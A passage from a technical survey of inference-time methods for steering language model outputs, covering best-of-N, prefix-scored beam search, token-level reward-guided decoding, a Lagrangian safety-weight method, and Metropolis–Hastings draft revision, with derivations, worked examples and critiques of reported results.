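| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 46.4 / 53.0 | 55.6 / 61.9 | 60.4 / 66.0 |

A wider beam was better in every row. But beam search did worse than a single unselected sample in 7 of the 24 cases, including all 6 for Llama on science. Best-of-N beat a single sample in all 32 cases, with an average gain of 7.8 points at N = 4 and 17.2 at N = 40.

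The narrowest beam and best-of-4 both generate four continuations at a time, so they use roughly the same number of tokens. Averaged over the same eight combinations of model, judge and subject, the beam lost 0.9 points while best-of-4 gained 7.8. With 20 continuations per step, the beam gained 10.5 points on average, which is within the range of gains for best-of-N between N = 4 and N = 40. The beam also needs far more scoring, since 20 continuations over as many as 30 steps can take 600 judge calls, compared with 20 for best-of-20.

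The most likely explanation is that the judges were much better at grading finished answers than at predicting how unfinished ones would turn out. The limit of 30 steps may also have cut off some long answers. Either way, good performance on complete answers did not guarantee a useful prefix score, so a builder has to test prefix scoring separately.

### More samples for the first blocks

Quamar and colleagues got much better results from blockwise best-of-N by varying the number of candidates from block to block. With a budget of 12 candidate blocks, for example, their method, AdaSearch, might try 6 candidates for the first block, then 3, 2 and 1, instead of 3 each time. Sampling more at the start helped because the reward varied most between candidates for the first block. Its variance fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth, so later choices had less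 effect.

They compared this with best-of-30 at an equal token budget on eight models. GPT-4.1 judged each output against an ordinary sample from the same model. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged across the eight models.

| Task | Best-of-30 | AdaSearch, more samples early |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Replies to harmful questions | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Positive film reviews | 80.8 | 86.1 |
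| School maths problems | 55.1 | 64.4 |

AdaSearch won in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and task. The same schedule also helped when applied to beam width. With Llama-3.1-8B on dialogue, the win rate was 82.2% when the beam started wide and narrowed, 78.5% when its width stayed constant, and 75.3% when it widened. The order was the same for the other three models.

These results conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. Whether a reply to a harmful question is acceptable often depends on whether it begins by refusing, and a positive review usually sounds positive from the start. But a detailed medical answer has to meet many criteria, some of them near the end.

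The detailed results for one model, DeepSeek-7B, suggest that something besides the search differed. On harmful questions, AdaSearch's reward was only slightly higher than best-of-30's (0.23 against 0.21), but its perplexity was much lower (10.7 against 34.8). Perplexity was just as low with the other two schedules, so the extra early samples cannot be the cause. If the blockwise outputs were more fluent for a reason unrelated to the search, such as different sampling settings, that could explain part of the higher win rate.

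A builder can test the idea with little effort by measuring how much the candidates' scores vary at each block. If they vary most at the start, a decreasing schedule makes sense. For an attribute that depends on the ending, such as whether an email closes with a clear request, that schedule would draw most of the samples too early.

### Rejecting blocks instead of ranking them

Rejection sampling can also work on one block at a time, which uses extra tokens only when a block is rejected. An earlier method, CARDS, ends a block when the model becomes uncertain about the next token. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fixed blocks of 15 or 30 tokens, so that a computer handling 64 requests at once can score all their blocks together. With blocks of varying length, all the requests have to wait for the longest block to finish.

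With 15-token blocks, STARS produced 185 accepted tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210 for ordinary sampling. Each rejection discarded 15 tokens in STARS and an average of 45 in CARDS. In the main quality test, 60.2% of STARS outputs and 64.5% of CARDS outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model won or tied against ordinary samples.

The reported speed and quality may come from different configurations. In the table that reports the speeds, STARS won 51.2% of comparisons and CARDS 51.5%, which on 300 prompts is indistinguishable from no improvement. STARS also ran at 88% of the speed of ordinary sampling, including scoring, so it must have rejected very few blocks. A stricter threshold would change more outputs and run more slowly. The engineering case for fixed blocks is sound, but these figures do not show how much a given improvement in quality would slow generation.

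### Choosing between a pool and a beam

Beam search and a pool of complete samples also differ in memory use, because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token of every text it is working on. Generating 20 complete samples of 128 tokens in parallel needs space for 2,560 tokens, besides the prompt. If its candidates share the stored results of their common prefixes, the RankGen beam needs space for at most 600 tokens, made up of two 100-token prefixes and 20 new blocks of 20 tokens. Generating the pool one sample at a time needs the least memory but takes the longest. The table's numbers use the two RankGen settings.

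| | Exhaustive reranking | Beam-search reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed | Accurate on complete outputs | Accurate on prefixes, and a forecast of the best ending, not the average one |
| Tokens generated | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Scorer calls | 20 | About 140 |
| Memory for outputs | 2,560 tokens in parallel, or 128 one at a time | Up to 600 tokens with shared prefixes |
| Typical failure | The pool contains no good output | The search drops the right opening early, then refines near-copies of a wrong one |
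| Best use | Attributes that only the whole text reveals, and that at least a few per cent of samples have | Attributes that build up sentence by sentence and are rare in whole outputs, with a tested prefix scorer |

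## Steering one token at a time

A beam search uses prefix scores to decide which unfinished texts to keep. A program can also use these scores to raise or lower the base model's probability for each possible next token. It then draws a token from the adjusted probabilities, so it only has to write one text.

### The exact next-token rule

The correct odds follow from the tilted distribution. Let s be the text so far and a a possible next token, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The tilted probability of starting with s is the sum of p(y)·exp(−βE(y))/Z over every complete output y that begins with s. Since p(y) is the base probability of s times that of the remaining tokens, the sum is

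```
p*(s) = p(s) · V(s) / Z
V(s)  = average of exp(−βE) over the base model's completions of s
```

The probability of a after s is p*(sa)/p*(s). Z cancels, leaving

```
p*(a|s) = p(a|s) · V(sa) / V(s)
```

Steering therefore multiplies each token's base probability by the average weight of the completions that begin with that token, and divides it by the average weight of all completions of the text so far. When the resulting probabilities are multiplied over a whole output, the intermediate averages cancel, leaving p(y)·exp(−βE(y))/Z. With exact values of V, a program could sample from the tilted distribution without generating any extra outputs.

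V(s) is easy to compute from the values one token further on, because it equals the sum of p(a|s)·V(sa) over the vocabulary. V(sa) is hard to compute because it is an average over all possible endings. Deng and colleagues give this rule but call it impractical for generation. Estimating V(sa) from 100 sampled endings for each of 20 candidate tokens at each step would mean generating about 16 million tokens for one 128-token reply.

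Practical methods therefore estimate the average with a prefix scorer, a network that takes the unfinished text as input. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls such a scorer a twist function.

### One step with three tokens

Suppose a reply to a complaint begins "We are", and the base model allows three next tokens. "Aware" leads to a routine reply with energy 1. "Sorry" leads half the time to a sincere apology (energy 0) and otherwise to "sorry you feel that way" (energy 3). "Not" leads to a reply with energy 0 one time in ten and energy 3 otherwise.

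At β = 1, the values V(sa) are 0.368, 0.525 and 0.145. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.184, 0.157 and 0.029, which add up to V(s) = 0.370. Dividing each product by this sum gives the exact probabilities. The table compares them with a common shortcut that multiplies each base probability by exp(−β · average energy).

| Next token | Base model | Average energy | Exact, β = 1 | Shortcut, β = 1 | Exact, β = 3 | Shortcut, β = 3 |
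|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aware | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.497 | 0.696 | 0.128 | 0.880 |
| sorry | 0.300 | 1.5 | 0.425 | 0.253 | 0.770 | 0.118 |
| not | 0.200 | 2.7 | 0.078 | 0.051 | 0.103 | 0.002 |

The exact rule favours "sorry" because later steps can steer towards the apology. The shortcut penalises the word for endings that the system would mostly avoid, and raising β increases the difference between the two.

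### Classifiers that predict the finished text

The simplest prefix scorer is a classifier. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) take complete texts labeled yes or no for the attribute, cut each one off at every possible point, and give every prefix the label of its complete text. A classifier trained on these examples estimates the probability that a text starting this way will end up with the attribute. At each step, the program takes the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the prefix extended with that token, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

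This is the exact rule when β = 1, exp(−E) is the probability of the attribute, and the training texts are samples from the base model. Yang and Klein met the last condition in a poetry test by training small recurrent networks on 10 million samples from GPT-2. The system had to complete a couplet with a second line that rhymed, had ten syllables and followed the right stress pattern. It succeeded for 44% of 154 opening lines, while the base model never did. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", the system wrote "pretty" after the seventh syllable, which left room for "clear" as the tenth.

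Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for stress, rhyme and sentence ending, and multiplied their probabilities. Multiplying works for complete texts, but it can give the wrong probability for a prefix. If half the continuations are both polite and formal and the other half are neither, the true probability of getting both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. A single classifier for the combination avoids this error.

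Earlier systems got their signal in other ways. PPLM (2019) used gradients from an attribute classifier to alter the base model's internal activations during generation. GeDi (2020) used a small language model to compare how probable each next token was given the wanted attribute and given its opposite. DExperts (2021) took the difference between the token scores of two small models, one trained on wanted text and the other on unwanted text, and added it to the base model's scores.

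### Reward models for prefixes

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a left-to-right reward model that predicts a number between 0 and 1, such as the degree of toxicity. For a training text of l tokens with label r̂, the loss adds up the squared error at every prefix:

```
loss = [ 1·(r₁ − r̂)² + 2·(r₂ − r̂)² + … + l·(r_l − r̂)² ] / (1 + 2 + … + l)
```

Later prefixes count more because they contain more evidence. In a text of 20 tokens, the last prediction has 9.5% of the weight and the first has 0.5%. During generation, the program appends each of the k most probable tokens to the text, scores the k results, multiplies each token's probability by exp(β · reward), and rescales the probabilities.

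Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average label of the texts that share the prefix, so the scorer learns an average reward, as in the shortcut column above. This average covers only the training texts, which for toxicity were two million human comments. A base model may continue the same prefix quite differently.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, average over the base model's own continuations instead. They offer two ways to train the scorer:

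- **CD-FUDGE** samples complete outputs from the base model, scores each one, and trains every prefix to predict the final reward.
- **CD-Q** trains the value of a prefix to match the average of the scorer's own values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only complete texts get the actual reward.

In the three-token example, CD-Q would set the average energy of "We are" to 0.5·1 + 0.3·1.5 + 0.2·2.7 = 1.49. CD-Q can learn from text the base model did not write, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities throughout training.

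Strictly speaking, these averages apply to only one base model, but Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also worked on a base model it was not trained for.

### Average reward or average weight

Controlled Decoding multiplies a token's probability by exp(β · average reward). Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that penalizes each token's divergence from the base model separately and assumes the base model will generate the remaining tokens without steering. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-output objective used in fine-tuning. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under the whole-output objective, Controlled Decoding can get too little reward or move too far from the base model.

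The difference is easy to calculate for a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If outputs that start with a certain token pass with probability q, the exact value is

```
V = 1 + q · (exp(β) − 1)
```

The exact rule multiplies the odds of a token with q = 0.5 over one with q = 0.1 by 4.7 at β = 5, and by at most 5 for any β. The average-reward rule multiplies them by 7.4 at β = 5 and by 55 at β = 10. So a scorer that accurately predicts the pass rate is enough for exact steering, as long as the program applies the exact rule to its prediction.

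For other rewards, Zhou and colleagues train the scorer to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, as a histogram. The program can then compute the average of exp(βr) for any β, so changing the steering strength doesn't require retraining the scorer, as it would if the scorer were trained directly on exp(βr).

Q♯ also changes the prefixes used to train the scorer. Steering leads to openings that the base model rarely writes, and a scorer trained only on the base model's own samples may be inaccurate there. Q♯ therefore starts each training text with the current steered system, switches to the frozen model at a random point, and records the final reward. It trains the scorer on these texts, then repeats the process with the improved scorer. On school maths problems, Q♯ was more accurate than Controlled Decoding and stayed closer to the base model. In other maths tests, a 1-billion-parameter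 scorer improved the performance of a 70-billion-parameter base model.

### Should the score depend on the base model?

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that a prefix's value should not depend on the base model, since the system is trying to improve that model. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Controlled Decoding favours the second opening because its average reward is higher (4 versus 0), even though the first can lead to the best reply. Their method, FaRMA, trains the score of a prefix to equal the highest score available one token later, so in principle the score equals the reward of the best possible ending.

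The exact rule already handles this example at β = 1. The average of exp(r) is 202 for the first opening and 55 for the second, so the rule favours the first by a factor of 3.7. The average also rightly depends on how likely the base model is to write each reply. If the reply worth 6 had a probability of one in a million after the first opening, and the reply worth −6 had the remaining probability, the average would drop to 0.003 and the exact rule would avoid that opening. A best-ending score would still rank that opening higher, and the system would then have to force an ending that the base model almost never writes. Such a score suits beam search better than sampling.

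### Reward models that score every token at once

Reward-Augmented Decoding has to score each candidate token separately. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoid this by making the reward model a language model itself. The reward of a response is its log-probability under this second model, π_r:

```
r(y) = log π_r(y₁) + log π_r(y₂|y₁) + … + log π_r(y_T|y₁ … y_T−1)
```

Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss for preference pairs to this sum, and as a by-product every token gets its own reward. One pass through π_r gives a probability for the whole vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from

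```
p(a|s) · π_r(a|s)^β     (rescaled to add up to one)
```

Xu and colleagues write the exponent as 1/β and prove that expressing the reward as a log-probability loses no generality. Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all outputs turns any reward r(y) into a log-probability, and this does not affect the tilt because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt.

The proof concerns the rewards of complete responses, and sampling token by token adds an approximation. In the proof's construction, π_r(a|s) is proportional to the sum of exp(r) over every possible completion. That sum counts fluent completions and gibberish equally, whereas V weights each completion by its probability under the base model. In practice, π_r starts as a pretrained language model and trains on responses from the base model, which probably reduces the problem.

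To control several attributes, GenARM needs a reward model for each and multiplies their probabilities, with an exponent for how much each one matters. *PARM* (2025) replaces them with one reward model that blends small sets of attribute-specific weights. In February 2026, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, removed the separate sets too. Their network computes one set of features h for all attributes, and then scales and shifts them:

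```
adjusted features = (1 + γ) · h + η
```

The vectors γ and η depend on the mix of attributes the user asks for, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% humour. Each training step draws a random mix, so one network learns the whole range of mixes.

Xie and colleagues used reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model to steer a 13-billion-parameter one for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The hypervolume in the table measures the range of reward combinations a system can reach by changing the weight on each reward (higher is better).

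| Method | Reward models run | Hypervolume | Time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 3 | 97.4 | 18.6 s |
| PARM | 1 | 119.2 | 8.7 s |
| UniARM | 1 | 125.6 | 8.7 s |

UniARM saves time by running one reward model instead of three, as PARM already did. UniARM's own contribution is the wider range. Automatic reward models labelled the training pairs and also supplied the rewards used to calculate the hypervolume, so these results are weak evidence of whether users would notice the difference.

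### What scoring costs

Suppose a program considers k = 20 candidate tokens at each of m = 128 steps. A scorer that reprocesses the whole reply for every candidate handles 20·(1 + 2 + … + 128) = 165,120 tokens, a total that grows as k·m². Reprocessing a 200-token prompt each time would add another 512,000.

A left-to-right scorer can store its intermediate results, because adding a token does not change the results for earlier tokens. It processes the prompt once, then only the new token of each candidate, for a total of k·m = 2,560 candidate tokens. A reward model that scores the full vocabulary in one pass needs to process only 128 tokens. Bidirectional scorers cannot reuse stored results, because each new token changes the representations of all the others.

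The added computation also depends on the relative size of the two models. Deng and Raffel used GPT-2 Small as the scorer and calculated that generation with steering takes 3.4 times as much computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. Storing results for k candidates also takes up memory, which reduces how many requests a computer can serve at once. In a summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues, a conventional token-by-token method took 19.4 seconds per output, while FaRMA, which makes a single call per step, took 2.99 seconds.

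### Scores that training never fixed

ARGS, a 2024 method, skips the training of a prefix scorer and applies an existing reward model to unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained on preferences between complete texts can give a prefix any score, because the training loss contains only the scores of complete texts. For instance, a model could give 0 to every prefix and the true reward to the finished text. It would rank complete texts perfectly but provide no guidance until the last token. Real networks generalise from complete texts to prefixes to some extent, but the training does not ensure it.

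Their remedy, PARGS, trains on prefixes directly. It cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length and assumes that the preferred response also has the better beginning. The table shows average rewards from a separate reward model, with standard errors of up to about 0.3.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
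| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS only on summaries. That was also the only task on which it kept up with best-of-10, which generates ten times as many tokens but scores only complete texts.

The 2025 paper describes a problem caused by PARGS's assumption. Suppose the best response shares its opening with two bad ones, and all three are compared with a mediocre response that opens differently. The shared opening wins one comparison and loses two, so PARGS ranks it below the mediocre response's opening. The scores depend on how often each opening leads to a good or bad ending in the preference data, and those frequencies may differ when the base model generates the text.

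### Wanted tokens that never get a score

Scoring only the k most probable tokens saves time but gives every other token a probability of zero. Yang and Klein give this as one reason FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, even with k = 200. Suppose the word "grateful" ranks 35th with a base probability of 0.002, and completions that start with it have, on average, 50 times the weight of the others. The exact rule would choose "grateful" 9% of the time, but it can never be chosen if only the top 20 tokens are scored.

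Removing the filter is risky because scores are least reliable for tokens that rarely appear in training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) steers by the ratio of a token's probability after preference training to its probability before. A comma with a probability of 0.9 both before and after has a ratio of 1. An absurd token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand has a ratio of 10, although the change may be noise. Berdoz and colleagues found that picking the token with the highest ratio, without any restriction, typically produces degenerate text.

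They therefore keep only tokens whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.06 when the most probable token has a probability of 0.6. When that token has a probability of only 0.05, the cutoff falls to 0.005 and many more tokens pass. This suits attribute control better than a fixed k because there is more room to steer where the base model has no strong preference. A longer list takes no extra time to score if the scorer covers the whole vocabulary in one pass, but it slows down a scorer that takes one candidate at a time.

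### Scorers with a different tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different families of models split it differently. Yang and Klein require the scorer to share the base model's tokenizer. GenARM and UniARM can't avoid this requirement, because they multiply two probabilities for the same token, which has to exist in both vocabularies.

A scorer that rates one candidate at a time is more flexible, because the program can turn each candidate back into plain text and tokenize it again for the scorer. Deng and Raffel's GPT-2 scorer steered LLaMA models, which have a different tokenizer. But an added token can change how the preceding letters split, so the scorer must recompute its stored results from that point on. Some candidates also end in the middle of a word, and the scorer may have had little training on such fragments. A builder who expects to change base models can avoid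 both problems by steering a whole sentence at a time, or can retrain the scorer with the new tokenizer.

### How much strength a text can take

At high strength, small errors in the scorer become large errors in the odds. If a scorer overrates a token by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program multiplies the token's odds by an extra factor of 2.7 at β = 5 and 55 at β = 20. The error can recur at every step, and one badly chosen word can cause the base model to continue badly. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports sentiment tests in which 95.2% of GeDi's text had the requested sentiment according to a classifier, but its perplexity was 75.8. The best of three ordinary samples had the requested sentiment 75.7% of the time, with a perplexity of 11.6.

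Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the mismatch between a scorer's training texts and the base model's output. They give their scorer the frozen model's internal features as input, reasoning that the base model has already learned to represent both kinds of text.

The β from the tilted distribution carries over to single tokens only if the scorer estimates the average of exp(−βE). If it estimates average reward instead, β is a separate setting that the builder has to tune. Token-level steering makes it easy to measure how far the system moves from the base model. The program has both the base and the steered probabilities at every step, so it can compute the KL divergence between them and add up the results over the output. Averaged over many outputs, this total is the KL divergence of the whole system from the base model, so the builder doesn't need a bound like the one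 used for best-of-N.

Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because models that diverge further show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. Spread evenly over 128 tokens, 10 nats is 0.078 per token, slightly less than the divergence produced by changing an even choice between two tokens to a 70–30 one. Steering therefore has to concentrate its changes on the few tokens that decide the attribute. A builder can try several values of β on held-out prompts, plot the attribute against total divergence, and choose the smallest β that reaches the target.

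Scoring complete outputs with the true energy can correct some of the errors caused by prefix scores that were too high or too low. The program generates several steered outputs and picks one with probability proportional to p(y)·exp(−βE(y))/q(y), where q(y) is the probability that the steered system gave to the output. This works as long as the steered system can still produce the outputs that p(y)·exp(−βE(y)) favors.

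### Setting a safety weight automatically

When a system has one score for helpfulness and another for harm, the builder must also decide how much the second one counts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, published in July 2026, introduces a method called LARA that calculates this weight from a limit on average harm. The builder supplies a reward r, a harm score c and a limit τ, and LARA replaces the reward with

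```
r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)
```

It then looks for the λ at which the average harm of the tilted distribution equals τ. Raising λ never raises that average, so a binary search works, increasing λ when the average is above τ and decreasing it otherwise. If the limit already holds at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. Every trial can reuse one set of base-model samples, reweighted by exp(β(r − λc)).

In the first section's example with four replies and β = 1, reply D makes up 20% of the outputs without a penalty. If D has a harm score of 1 and the others have 0, its share falls to 8.5% at λ = 1 and 3.3% at λ = 2. With a limit of 5%, the search therefore gives λ = 1.56.

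LARA calculates λ and leaves β to the builder. The calculation is exact for the tilted distribution over complete outputs, apart from sampling error. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, but the calculated λ still met the limit in tests with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Smaller values violated it, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. For token-level steering, the calculation is a heuristic because the steered system doesn't sample from the tilted distribution.

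In the same tests, which used 1,024 prompts and reward models as judges, the token-level methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q all made the Llama model less helpful than it was without steering, though also less harmful. CD-Q did best of the three when GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs, and its harmlessness improved steadily as λ rose. This fits the theory, since only CD-Q trains its prefix scores to predict the final reward. The ranking reverses the one Rashid and colleagues found, but they tested CD-FUDGE rather than CD-Q, and the LARA team had to write its own version of CD-Q.

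A builder who steers token by token can still start with LARA's λ, then measure the harm of the steered outputs and adjust λ until their average harm is within the limit. Each adjustment requires generating new text. Because the limit applies only to the average, a few replies can still be seriously harmful.

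## Steering by revising whole drafts

A program that starts from a complete draft can apply the ordinary energy function to the whole text, change part of it, and compare the new energy with the old. It doesn't need to predict how each choice will turn out, as it would if it chose tokens one at a time. The model that computes the energy can be bidirectional and use its own tokenizer, and it can score properties that depend on the ending. However, the program has to rewrite the text many times, and each revision usually can't start until the previous one is finished.

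### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

A program that kept only improvements would get stuck at the first draft that no single change improves. Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a general statistical method, sometimes accepts a worse draft, at a rate that makes the tilted distribution the long-run result. Write q(y′|y) for the probability of proposing y′ when the current draft is y:

```
start with a complete draft y
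repeat:
    propose a changed draft y′
    A = [ p*(y′) · q(y|y′) ] / [ p*(y) · q(y′|y) ]
    replace y with y′ with probability min(1, A); otherwise keep y
```

Z cancels in p*(y′)/p*(y). The q terms correct for how the program proposes drafts. Without them, drafts that are easy to propose would come up too often.

The rule works because, in the long run, the program moves from one draft to another as often as it moves back, for every pair of drafts. In the first section's example of four replies to a complaint, with β = 1 and each proposal drawn fresh from the base model, the acceptance probability is min(1, exp(E(y) − E(y′))). In the long run the program is at reply C 36.5% of the time. It proposes B in 30% of those steps and accepts with probability e^(−1), or 0.37, so 4.0% of all steps go from C to B. It is at B 26.9% of the time, proposes C in 15% of those steps and always accepts,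 so 4.0% of all steps also go from B to C.

A short run can end far from this balance. At β = 5, reply D should come up 80% of the time, but the base model proposes it in only 5% of steps. A run that starts at C has a 43% chance of being at D after 12 steps, and that chance takes more than 40 steps to reach 75%. Revision with fresh drafts as proposals is little better than best-of-N done one draft at a time.

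Revising drafts becomes worthwhile when a proposed rewrite keeps the good part of the current draft. Suppose the two halves of a reply are each acceptable 10% of the time, independently, so that both are acceptable in one draft in 100. A program rewrites either the whole reply or just the second half, with equal probability, and accepts each rewrite unless it has fewer acceptable halves than the current draft. Starting from a draft with no acceptable half, it needs 49 proposals on average, which use as many tokens as 37 full drafts, while independent sampling needs 100 full drafts. Faults in the first half take longer to fix, because changing it means replacing the second half too.

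### Energy-Based Decoding

Wang and colleagues use this kind of partial rewriting in Energy-Based Decoding. With their default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw four drafts from the frozen model and score them with a reward model. From then on, express every reward as S, the number of standard deviations above the mean of these four.
2. Start from the best of the four.
3. Divide the current draft into 12 blocks and pick a block boundary at random. Keep the text before it and let the base model write a new ending.
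4. Score the complete new draft and accept it with probability min(1, exp(β · (S_new − S_old))), where β = 3.5.
5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 twelve times and return the current draft.

The acceptance rule contains only rewards, although the tilted distribution also depends on the base model's probabilities. To see why, write h for the text before the cut, e for the old ending and e′ for the new one:

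```
    p(h) · p(e′|h) · exp(β S_new)  ×  P(cut) · p(e|h)
A = --------------------------------------------------
    p(h) · p(e|h)  · exp(β S_old)  ×  P(cut) · p(e′|h)

  = exp( β · (S_new − S_old) )
```

As with resampling from a pool, the base model's probabilities already determine how often each ending is generated. The program therefore needs only a model that can continue a given opening, not access to its token probabilities.

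For example, suppose the four first drafts have a mean reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the best has a reward of 5.4, so S = 1.2. A revision with a reward of 6 always replaces that draft. A revision with a reward of 5 has S = 1.0, and the program accepts it with probability exp(3.5 · (1.0 − 1.2)) = exp(−0.7), or 50%. The probability is 17% at a reward of 4.4 and 3% at 3.4.

Standardising the rewards lets the same β work for reward models with different scales, but it also makes the real strength of the steering depend on the prompt. In the example, β = 3.5 amounts to 1.75 per unit of reward. If the four drafts had been nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the strength would have been 17.5, and the program would have treated trivial differences as important. A standard deviation estimated from four samples is also typically off by about 40%, so two runs on the same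 prompt can have quite different targets. If the energy is already calibrated, it is better to omit this step.

The cancellation also requires the probability of choosing a given cut to be the same before and after the revision. QAlign, a very similar method described in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), cuts at any token with equal probability. A given cut therefore has a 1/200 chance in a 200-token draft and a 1/400 chance in a 400-token one, so QAlign's acceptance rule multiplies A by the old length divided by the new length. Without this factor, the program would visit texts in proportion to their tilted probability multiplied by their length.

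Energy-Based Decoding has no such factor. It divides every draft into the same number of blocks, so the boundaries move when the length changes. If a revision from token 60 turns a 240-token draft into a 600-token one, the program cannot undo it from the same cut, because the nearest boundaries are now at tokens 50 and 100. This makes the rule approximate when lengths vary, though stopping after only 12 steps is probably a larger source of error.

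### How well Energy-Based Decoding works

Wang and colleagues tested five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. Three of the six benchmarks have checkable answers: GPQA (science), Math500 and HumanEval (code). The other three use judges: AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions), MT-Bench (conversation) and WritingBench. The comparison method, Power Sampling, also revises drafts by Metropolis–Hastings, but it favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability and uses no reward.

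Each cell lists the results for direct generation, Power Sampling and Energy-Based Decoding, in that order. The first results column shows the average share of correct answers on the three checkable benchmarks, and the last shows the time per question on those benchmarks.

| Base model | Correct answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.155 / 0.195 / 0.262 | 1.5 / 2.3 / 3.9 | 6 / 383 / 80 |
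| Mistral-7B | 0.108 / 0.126 / 0.168 | 2.2 / 1.6 / 7.2 | 8 / 1,167 / 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.398 / 0.513 / 0.557 | 8.6 / 7.5 / 21.0 | 10 / 343 / 94 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.544 / 0.622 / 0.632 | 8.8 / 29.2 / 44.5 | 12 / 477 / 128 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.329 / 0.382 / 0.538 | 14.6 / 12.7 / 28.2 | 28 / 1,482 / 626 |

The gains over direct generation are large and appear in every row. The lead over Power Sampling is less certain for Qwen3-8B-Base on the checkable benchmarks, where it comes from answering one more GPQA question correctly and solving four more HumanEval problems. On writing, Power Sampling lowered the scores of all five models, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's own probability is a poor measure of quality.

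Wang and colleagues emphasise that their method is 2.4 to 17.6 times as fast as Power Sampling on these questions, but it is 8 to 22 times slower than direct generation. With Qwen3-8B-Base, direct generation takes 11.56 seconds and their method takes 127.76 seconds. On the three judged benchmarks, their method is 20 to 35 times slower than direct generation.

Best-of-N is the obvious alternative for a similar amount of compute. Twelve partial rewrites produce about as much text as six full drafts, so with the four starting drafts the total is close to that of best-of-10, which can generate all its drafts in parallel. Wang and colleagues describe best-of-N as particularly relevant but report no results for it in either the main table or the appendix, which consists of 30 worked cases. In two of those cases, the program rejected every revision and returned the best of the four starting drafts.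 They reached 81.4% accuracy by increasing the starting pool to 25 drafts, but no more than 79.6% by changing β, the number of steps or the number of blocks. Reranking the starting drafts may therefore account for a good part of the improvement.

Much of the rest may come from changes in the form of the output. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it. On Math500, the method raised the share of Llama-3-8B's outputs with an answer in the required box from 3.2% to 28.5%, while accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. This is encouraging for attribute control, since a required format is an attribute, but it is weak evidence that the method can control properties such as politeness.

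Reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters gave similar results on Math500. On HumanEval, the smallest gave the best results for all three base models tested, and with Qwen2.5-7B it beat the largest by 12 points. This is odd if the larger reward models are more accurate.

### Using every draft in the chain

Metropolis–Hastings produces a series of drafts. Energy-Based Decoding returns only the last one, while QAlign uses them all. For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over the drafts. For open-ended tasks, it returns the draft that shares the most words with the others.

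Faria and Smith ran QAlign for 1,024 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a general-purpose reward model and five benchmarks of maths, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following. QAlign averaged 67.1, compared with 53.5 for best-of-1,024. Most of that gap comes from voting, since a plain majority vote over 1,024 ordinary samples, without a reward model, scored 62.3.

The closest comparison to QAlign is a vote weighted by exp(βr), which scored 59.2. It has the same target and differs only in drawing independent samples. The two would agree with unlimited samples, so the gap reflects how poorly a weighted pool can approximate the target when a few drafts hold most of the weight.

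Unlike best-of-N, QAlign also resists overoptimisation. Extra samples in best-of-N keep increasing how strongly it steers, while extra steps in QAlign bring it closer to a fixed target, though that target will still be wrong if the energy is wrong. On school maths problems, with a reward model trained for the task, best-of-N was ahead for a while as the budget grew, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling.

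To set β, Faria and Smith tried values on 128 training questions until the program accepted about half of its proposals. The acceptance rate is a convenient check for any method of this kind, because the energy has little effect if the program accepts nearly everything, and the draft hardly changes if it accepts almost nothing. The rate doesn't measure whether the resulting text has the attribute often enough, so the builder still has to test that separately.

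### Changing one token at a time

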